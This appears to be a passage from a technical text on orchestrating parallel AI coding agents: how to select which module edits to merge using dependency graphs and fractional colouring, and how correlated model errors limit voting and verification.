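Contracts have to exist before the work starts. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) considers how an orchestrator should choose which edits to merge after each agent has returned an edit to one module of a faulty program.

Their example is a shop program that should apply a discount once and doesn't apply it at all. Either the pricing module or the checkout module could do it. A third module prints receipts and has an unrelated fault. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 if pricing and checkout apply the discount, and let *x*₃ be 1 if the receipt works. The program's loss, a score where lower is better, is

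*F* = 2(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (1 − *x*₃).

The unrepaired program has a loss of 2 + 1 = 3.

| Edits merged | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 1 | 2 |
| Checkout | 1 | 2 |
| Receipt | 2 | 1 |
| Pricing and checkout | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 1 |
| Pricing and receipt | 0 | 3 |

Applied separately, the three edits reduce the loss by 2, 2 and 1, which adds up to 5, but merging them all reduces it by only 1, from 3 to 2, because the program then applies the discount twice. All three edits pass when checked individually, and the merged program passes a final check that tests only for improvement. The best result comes from leaving out one of the good edits.

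Testing every combination of edits would find a defect that appears only when individually acceptable edits are combined, but *n* edits have 2^*n* combinations. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik avoid this by testing each edit alone in the same starting program, then using knowledge of which modules can affect each other.

### How much improvement a merge can always keep

That knowledge takes the form of a *dependency graph*, whose nodes are the modules. An edge joins two modules if some term of the loss depends on both, which in practice means that some test exercises both. In the example, an edge joins pricing and checkout, and the receipt has no edges. Unlike a task graph, this graph is undirected and doesn't show the order of work.

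An *independent set* is a group of modules with no edges among them, such as pricing and receipt. No term of the loss depends on more than one module in the set, so the gain from merging edits to these modules is exactly the sum of their separate gains. The orchestrator can therefore calculate the result without running the merged version.

Colouring the modules so that no two joined by an edge share a colour gives a lower bound on the largest gain an independent set can have. The modules of each colour form an independent set, so if three colours are enough, the set with the most gain has at least a third of the total.

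Weighting the sets can improve on this. A *fractional colouring* gives each independent set a weight λ so that the weights of the sets containing any given module add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the *fractional chromatic number*, χ_f. For five modules in a ring, each joined to its two neighbours, an ordinary colouring needs three colours. The ring has five pairs of modules that are not neighbours, and each module belongs to two of those pairs. Giving each pair a weight of ½ therefore meets this condition for every module, with a total weight of 2.5.

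The orchestrator adds up the single gains in each weighted set and merges the set with the highest sum. This always keeps at least 1/χ_f of the total. The proof compares two bounds on the weighted sum Σ λ(*I*)*W*(*I*), where *W*(*I*) is the sum of the single gains *g*(*b*) from the modules *b* in set *I*.

- Each module counts with a total weight of at least 1, and no gain is negative, so the weighted sum is at least Σ *g*(*b*), the total gain.
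- No set has a higher sum than the best one, and the weights add up to χ_f, so the weighted sum is at most χ_f times the best *W*(*I*).

The best set therefore gains at least Σ *g*(*b*)/χ_f. In the discount example, Σ *g*(*b*) is 5 and χ_f is 2, so the best set must gain at least 2.5. That set consists of pricing and receipt, and it gains 3.

No rule that only selects among the same edits can guarantee a larger share. The proof constructs a worst case for any dependency graph. By linear programming duality, we can give each module a value so that the values sum to χ_f over all modules but to at most 1 over any independent set. Suppose each edit, applied alone, gains its module's value, and any two edits to joined modules incur a penalty larger than χ_f. The single gains then add up to χ_f, but a selection gains at most 1 if it has no joined pair and makes the program worse if it has one.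 So the best possible selection keeps 1/χ_f of the total.

The guarantee is weak when every module affects every other. For a program with four such modules, χ_f is 4, and the guarantee is no better than that of keeping the single best edit. An orchestrator can still do better by rewriting an edit, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The method may also keep more of the gain on real collections of edits than its worst-case guarantee. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik tried it on road maps, where five simple search programs each improved one region and the regions formed a ring. The method was guaranteed to keep 40% of the total gain, and it kept 57% over 90 runs. Merging every edit kept 8% and made the solution worse in 31 runs, although each edit had helped on its own.

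### Testing the full union as well

Interactions can also be helpful. If a test needs both the converter and the layout module to work, repairing either one alone doesn't make it pass, so the gains measured for single repairs don't include it. An independent set would then exclude one of the two repairs, even though the test needs both.

Li, Demidovich and Richtárik therefore add a rule to also test the *union*, the program with every individually helpful edit merged. The orchestrator keeps the better of the union and the best independent set. The extra test can't reduce the gain in that round, so the guarantee still holds.

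The rule combines both placements of checks. Tests of single edits show which ones help, and the test of the union shows whether they help together. Unlike an ordinary part check, each single-edit test runs the whole program, so it costs as much as a merge with a final check. With the invented costs of the previous section, that is 13 instead of 2. Testing four edits singly therefore costs 52, not counting the test of the union.

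### What happened with conflicting repairs

The first experiment used seven small programs of three modules each. In six of them, either of two neighbouring modules could do a required job, such as applying a coupon, but doing it in both caused an error. Separate agents repaired the modules at the same time. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each program three times and Claude Sonnet 5 once, for a total of 28 runs. In 11 runs, the first edits to the two neighbouring modules each worked alone but failed when combined. The table counts the runs that ended with every test passing.

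| How the orchestrator merges | Solved, 11 runs with a first-round conflict | Solved, 17 other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merge everything | 0 | 17 |
| Merge everything if the result improves | 1 | 17 |
| Best independent set | 11 | 17 |
| Better of the best independent set and the union | 11 | 17 |

In the coupon program, a final check alone was not enough. The program began with 21 failing tests. Both agents repaired their modules and added the discount, which left five failures. In the next round, both removed the discount in response, which again left five failures. Then both added it back. Testing the two removals separately broke the cycle, because the orchestrator could accept one and leave the other module unchanged. An orchestrator that sends an interaction defect back to every agent involved risks the same loop.

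The 11 conflicts come from only a few programs. With Haiku, the rules that test edits individually did better than merging everything on four programs and tied with it on three, which is too little data for a firm statistical conclusion.

A harder experiment used 16 designs of five or ten modules, with three runs of each and up to three rounds of repair. The agents used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from 2024. The programs initially failed an average of 34.4 tests.

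| How the edits came about and merged | Failing tests at the end |
|---|---|
| Parallel agents, merge everything | 20.0 |
| Parallel agents, merge everything if the result improves | 19.6 |
| Parallel agents, best independent set | 6.2 |
| Parallel agents, better of that set and the union | 6.3 |
| One agent, one module per call | 12.3 |
| One agent, any modules, up to twice the tokens | 20.5 |

The rule that also tests the union did better than merging everything in all 48 runs. It used fewer agent calls (17 against 23) but six times as many evaluations of the whole program. None of the parallel methods fully repaired any program, so this is evidence only of better partial progress. The last row is also a poor measure of what one agent can do, because the software couldn't read the format of many of its answers.

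Testing the union didn't help here. With ordinary colours in place of weighted sets, it raised the average number of failing tests from 6.2 to 7.9. A union that looks better in one round can leave a program that is harder to repair in the next.

### When testing every edit costs more than it saves

On the small programs, one agent working alone was the best choice, and it solved all 28 runs. With Haiku, its input cost was about a quarter of that of the teams that tested each edit separately, and it took about a third of the time. An agent that writes both pricing and checkout can see that it has already applied the discount.

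Among the parallel methods, merging everything did best under a tight budget. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik set a limit equal to nine typical agent calls and counted each evaluation of the whole program as one call. Within that limit, merging everything solved 12 of 21 Haiku runs, while the two rules that test edits singly each solved 8. Under a ten-minute limit, with one minute for each step of testing, merging everything again solved 12, but the best independent set solved 17 and the rule with the union solved 13.

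Parallel work was faster for larger programs. With 32 modules and five faults in each, one agent took 15.3 minutes and the team took 4.1, at about twice the input cost. These times are calculated from the recorded length of each call and exclude the orchestrator's testing. Without testing time, the team is 3.7 times as fast as one agent. It would be 2.4 times as fast if each testing step took one minute, and 1.3 times as fast if each took five. With four modules, one agent was faster in every case.

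These larger programs had contracts that stated which module was responsible for what, and no conflicts arose. On the small programs whose contracts left this open, 11 of 24 runs had a conflict. Merging everything was therefore just as successful on the larger programs and needed fewer tests. After the first round, the best independent set left between 19 and 156 tests failing, so it would have been a poor place to stop. The union left no tests failing in 11 of the 12 programs and two in the other.

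In another benchmark, with five modules in a ring and clear contracts, applying all the repairs together produced a larger gain than the sum of their individual gains in all 12 runs. Leaving out any of the repairs would have been a mistake.

As with part checks, the orchestrator can avoid most of the extra testing by waiting for a failure, since no selection can do better than a union that passes every test. The first union passed every test in all 17 small runs without a conflict. At the invented prices above, single tests for four modules would add 52, but only after a failure. That averages about 0.5 per run if 1% of unions fail, and about 24 if 11 in 24 fail.

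### What the orchestrator has to know

The guarantee depends on an exact evaluator, which measures the loss of any program without error. The orchestrator had one in the repair experiments because it ran the hidden tests as well as those the agents saw. A language model that judges a merged report is not that precise. If it overrates an edit, the orchestrator may keep a harmful change.

The orchestrator also needs a dependency graph. Adding an unnecessary edge is safe, although it can lower the guaranteed share. Omitting a real dependency may put two conflicting edits in the same set. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik suggest taking the edges from the modules that each test uses, from declared interfaces or from a cautious analysis of the code.

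These two requirements can fail together. Suppose the shop program has no test that follows an order from pricing through checkout. Then no term of the measured loss depends on both modules, so the graph has no edge between them, and no test fails when the discount applies twice. The orchestrator merges both edits, measures no harm and delivers the defect. The price service has the same problem unless someone writes a test that reads a price before and after a bulk update.

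Some changes are useful only as a pair. If one agent renames the invoice field and another updates the code that reads it, each edit breaks the program when tested alone, so the method rejects both before combining them. The orchestrator can treat the pair as one edit if it knows in advance that the two belong together. A similar problem arises when building a program from scratch on benchmarks such as ProgramBench, where each edit alone produces zero gain until a file connects the modules.

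The method also does not cover changes made after the last test. Lyu and colleagues found main-agent edits that broke subagents' finished modules. Such edits would break a verified merge just as easily, so any later change to the merged program needs its own test.

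## When branches share the same error

Two modules or subagents with no interface between them can still fail together, for example because one language model wrote both modules or because both subagents read the same faulty bank export. Except for the shared plan, the calculations so far have assumed that branches fail independently.

Shared errors do the most harm to duplicate parts merged by vote. In the earlier example of three subagents that are each wrong 10% of the time, independent errors made the majority wrong in 2.8% of cases. Suppose instead that something misleads all three in 5% of cases, and that in the other cases each errs independently with probability 5.3%. Each subagent is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding voters cannot bring that below 5%.

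### How often models make the same mistake

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs, written by different models in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which every agent had read.

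Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a majority of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar shortfall with 12 models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

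Models' errors also overlap outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

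Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They converted the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges,

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The errors of ten judges built on small open models correlated at 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4. This effective number measures statistical information and doesn't predict how often the majority is right. Adding weaker open models to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number, but on one benchmark the three leading models alone voted more accurately (93.3% against 91.5%). On another, the mixed group did better.

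### Nine votes and a shared failure

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, worked out when a close vote is the right place for a check. Their model can be pictured as nine subagents deciding whether a payment was a business expense. In 90% of cases, each is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. In the other 10%, a *shared failure* occurs, for instance because all nine read the same outdated document, and each is wrong with probability 0.8. The orchestrator takes the majority verdict but can ask a verifier to replace it with the verifier's own, which is wrong 2% of the time.

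Without checks, the majority is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases and 98% of shared failures, or 11.57% overall. Shared failures cause more than four fifths of those errors.

The orchestrator can't see which state it is in, only how the votes split. The gain from a check at a given split is the majority's error rate there minus the verifier's. Let *k* be the number of votes on the larger side. The majority is wrong if exactly *k* subagents are wrong and right if exactly 9 − *k* are, so its error rate is

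*e*(*k*) = P(*k* wrong) / [P(*k* wrong) + P(9 − *k* wrong)],

where each probability is 0.9 times its value in ordinary cases plus 0.1 times its value in a shared failure.

Take a unanimous vote, and suppose that a shared failure makes each subagent wrong 90% of the time instead of 80%. All nine are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.0387, plus a negligible amount from ordinary cases. All nine are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8⁹ = 0.1208. A unanimous verdict is therefore wrong 0.0387 / 0.1595 = 24.3% of the time, and a check gains 22.3 points. The same calculation gives every other split:

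| Split of the votes | Majority wrong, 80% worker error in a shared failure | Gain from a check | Majority wrong, 90% worker error | Gain from a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 24.0 points | 20.8% | 18.8 points |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 9.2 | 4.2% | 2.2 |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 8.1 | 6.0% | 4.0 |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 8.0 | 12.5% | 10.5 |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 8.0 | 24.3% | 22.3 |

At 80%, a shared failure is the mirror image of an ordinary case. A split of any given width is equally likely in both, so the width doesn't show whether a shared failure has occurred. A close split does indicate bad luck in ordinary cases, which is why close votes gain most from inspection. At 90%, unanimity is almost three times as likely in a shared failure as in an ordinary case, so it is a warning sign.

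Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared three ways of allocating the same number of checks. The first checks the close votes (5–4 and 6–3), the second checks cases picked at random, and the third starts with the vote splits where a check helps most.

| Worker error in a shared failure | Cases checked | Final error, close votes | Final error, random | Final error, highest gain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
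| 80% | 26% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

In the second row, checking close votes is worse than choosing at random, because over two thirds of the checks go to 6–3 splits, where the majority is most reliable. Ranking by gain puts the unanimous votes first in line for checking and the 5–4 splits next.

A workflow that sends only disagreements to a person has an extreme form of the same weakness. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), a study of agents that rank security alerts, points out that when the agents agree on an error, the person never sees the case.

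Ranking by gain requires error rates that a designer rarely knows. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest sampling cases at every vote margin, labelling them with the correct answers, and estimating how often the majority and the verifier are wrong. They also recommend recording which sources each branch used, since nine votes based on one document deserve less trust than nine based on separate documents.

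The nine-vote model is synthetic, but one measurement supports its central assumption that votes are independent once the shared cause is fixed. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 language models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Repeated answers from one model were practically uncorrelated around its typical error on a question, while the typical errors of different models correlated at about 0.65. However, the degree of shared error varied by question, so the nine-vote model's two states are a simplification.

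### What a branch should pass upward

Large teams often vote in stages. Suppose three branch leads each collect three of the nine votes and report only the majority. If the branches contain two, two and zero votes for "business expense", two leads report "business" and that becomes the team's answer, although only four of the nine subagents voted for it. Such a reversal occurs in 54 of the 512 possible voting patterns.

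When workers err 80% of the time in shared failures, reporting majorities raises the final error from 11.57% to 12.42%. Reporting vote counts instead restores the original verdict in every case. The orchestrator still receives three messages rather than nine, and each is one bit longer. The counts also preserve the overall margin, which the orchestrator needs to decide where to check.

### When the checker shares the failure

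So far we have assumed that whatever misled the subagents does not affect the verifier. If the verifier reads the same outdated document and is always wrong in a shared failure, checking every case gives an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without any checks. With an unaffected verifier, the error rate would be 2%.

Checking still helps at a 5–4 split, where the majority is wrong 26% of the time and this verifier 11.8%. Checking only those cases reduces the error to 10.39%. At every other split, the majority is now more reliable than the verifier. This is the worst case, though. If the verifier were wrong in half of shared failures, checking everything would still reduce the error to 6.8%. Checking everything becomes harmful only when the verifier is wrong in about 98% of shared failures.

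Real checkers lie in between. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context with no indication of which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was the model's own, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was in general. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models and found that filtering answers through a checker raised accuracy most when the checker came from another model family and least when a model checked itself. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

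A shared misreading can also get into a test, even an executable one, as when a planner misreads the task and then writes the tests for it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, notes or tests. The effect is similar when a subagent and its checker rely on the same degraded tool, which is the case Anand and Singh model.

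### Auditing where the answers diverge

When subagents disagree, the orchestrator can get better results by examining where their reasoning diverges than by counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentAuditor, which splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges equivalent steps into a tree, so that agents share a path until their reasoning diverges. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared path and the next few steps of every branch, then chooses the branch with the best evidence. In one arithmetic problem about ordering pizza, it rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another that added a nonexistent guest.

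AgentAuditor was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than majority voting across four ways of organizing the agents and four benchmarks. The gap was much larger on school arithmetic problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. Voting fails on all of these by definition. An ordinary judge model, which read the complete answers, found the right answer in 6.7% of them, and AgentAuditor did so in 65.4%. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97.3% of the time. It used 973 tokens per problem, against the judge's 1,762, because it read only the passages around each fork.

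The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the advantage on arithmetic fell from about 4 points with the weakest to about half a point with the strongest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do little when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. Those cases are the unanimous errors in the nine-vote model, so an audit of the forks would miss the cases that account for most of the damage from a severe shared failure.

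### Complementary parts fail less often but together

When all the parts are needed, shared errors raise the chance of success, as the example of the shared plan showed. If four modules are each defective with probability 0.10 and fail independently, all four are sound 65.6% of the time. If half of that risk comes from a shared cause, as in the three-voter example, the figure rises to 0.95 × 0.947⁴ = 76.5%.

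A shared cause weakens the case for checking parts. At the prices in the cost comparison, checking every part and the result costs 67.0 whether errors are independent or share a cause, because each module needs the same number of attempts on average. Checking only the result and remaking everything after a failure costs 85.0 with independent errors and 72.9 with the shared cause. If the modules always failed together, it would cost 62.0, less than checking every part and the result.

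Those figures assume that a new attempt can avoid the shared cause. If the cause is the bank export, every remade module will contain the same error until the orchestrator repairs the export. The check therefore belongs at the export, just as it belongs at the supplier when branches in a factory share one.

### One different check or several similar ones

Similar checks run into a limit much as similar voters do. *DIANOIA* (2026), which presents a system for multi-agent reasoning, gives a formula for it. If each of *R* reviewers misses an error with probability ε, and ρ measures how far their mistakes coincide, all of them miss it with probability

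ρε + (1 − ρ)ε^*R*.

With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, four reviewers together miss 10.1% of errors, and a thousand would still miss 10%. Pairing one of these reviewers with a check that also misses 20% of errors, but for unrelated reasons, cuts the miss rate to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Even if the unrelated check catches only half of all errors, the pair misses 10%, about the same as the four reviewers.

The same reasoning applies to the four modules. Suppose every check has a detection rate of 80%, and the orchestrator remakes whatever a check rejects. When there is a shared cause, such as a misread request, the part checks can't see errors that come from it. A final check of a different kind, such as a run on an old bank statement with known totals, detects them as well as any other error. Ignoring defects from the merge, the user receives a defective program this often:

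| Checks | Independent errors | Half the risk from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Four part checks | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| One final check of a different kind | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| One final check with the same blind spot | 9.5% | 9.4% |

The part checks let slightly fewer defects through when errors are independent, but the different final check is clearly better when errors share a cause. The last row shows that this benefit comes from the final check's different blind spots, not from its position after the merge. Itkin's finding that many medium correctors can beat a single strong one comes from a model with uncorrelated faults, so it doesn't settle which is better when errors share a cause.

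Direct experimental support is limited. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, and the difference between that and the mixed pair's result wasn't statistically significant. Some of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The 56.7% was also the highest result among several possible pairings of the same runs, and the lowest was 44.7%.

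Using a model from a different family doesn't guarantee different errors. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a system in which some models propose quotations for or against a claim and an auditor decides what each quotation shows. They replaced an auditor from the Qwen family with one from Google's Gemma family, then looked at claims that a single Qwen judge had got wrong. Of the claims it decided, the system got 32 of 59 wrong with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 wrong with the Qwen one. As judges, the Gemma model and the larger Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The largest improvement came from pairing a large judge that often declined to decide with a smaller, more decisive one, but this only raised the large judge's accuracy to that of the small one alone.

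Checking with the same model can also work, since the model can be made to check in a different way. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes this success to comparing several attempts, examining one claim at a time and using checklists drawn from past failures. The model can still miss errors in claims that no check examines.

A different check also has to examine the cases that the existing check misjudges. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four checkers with separate blind spots, each able to reject an answer on its own, cut the lowest achievable error rate from 25% to 14%. Perfect audits of a random 40% of answers cut it only to 22%, because the existing checker already judged most of those answers well. A designer can find out which checks differ by running them on the same known faults and counting how many each pair misses together. None of these experiments compared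 part checks with a different final check on complementary modules, so the advantage in the table depends on how many faults both kinds of check miss.
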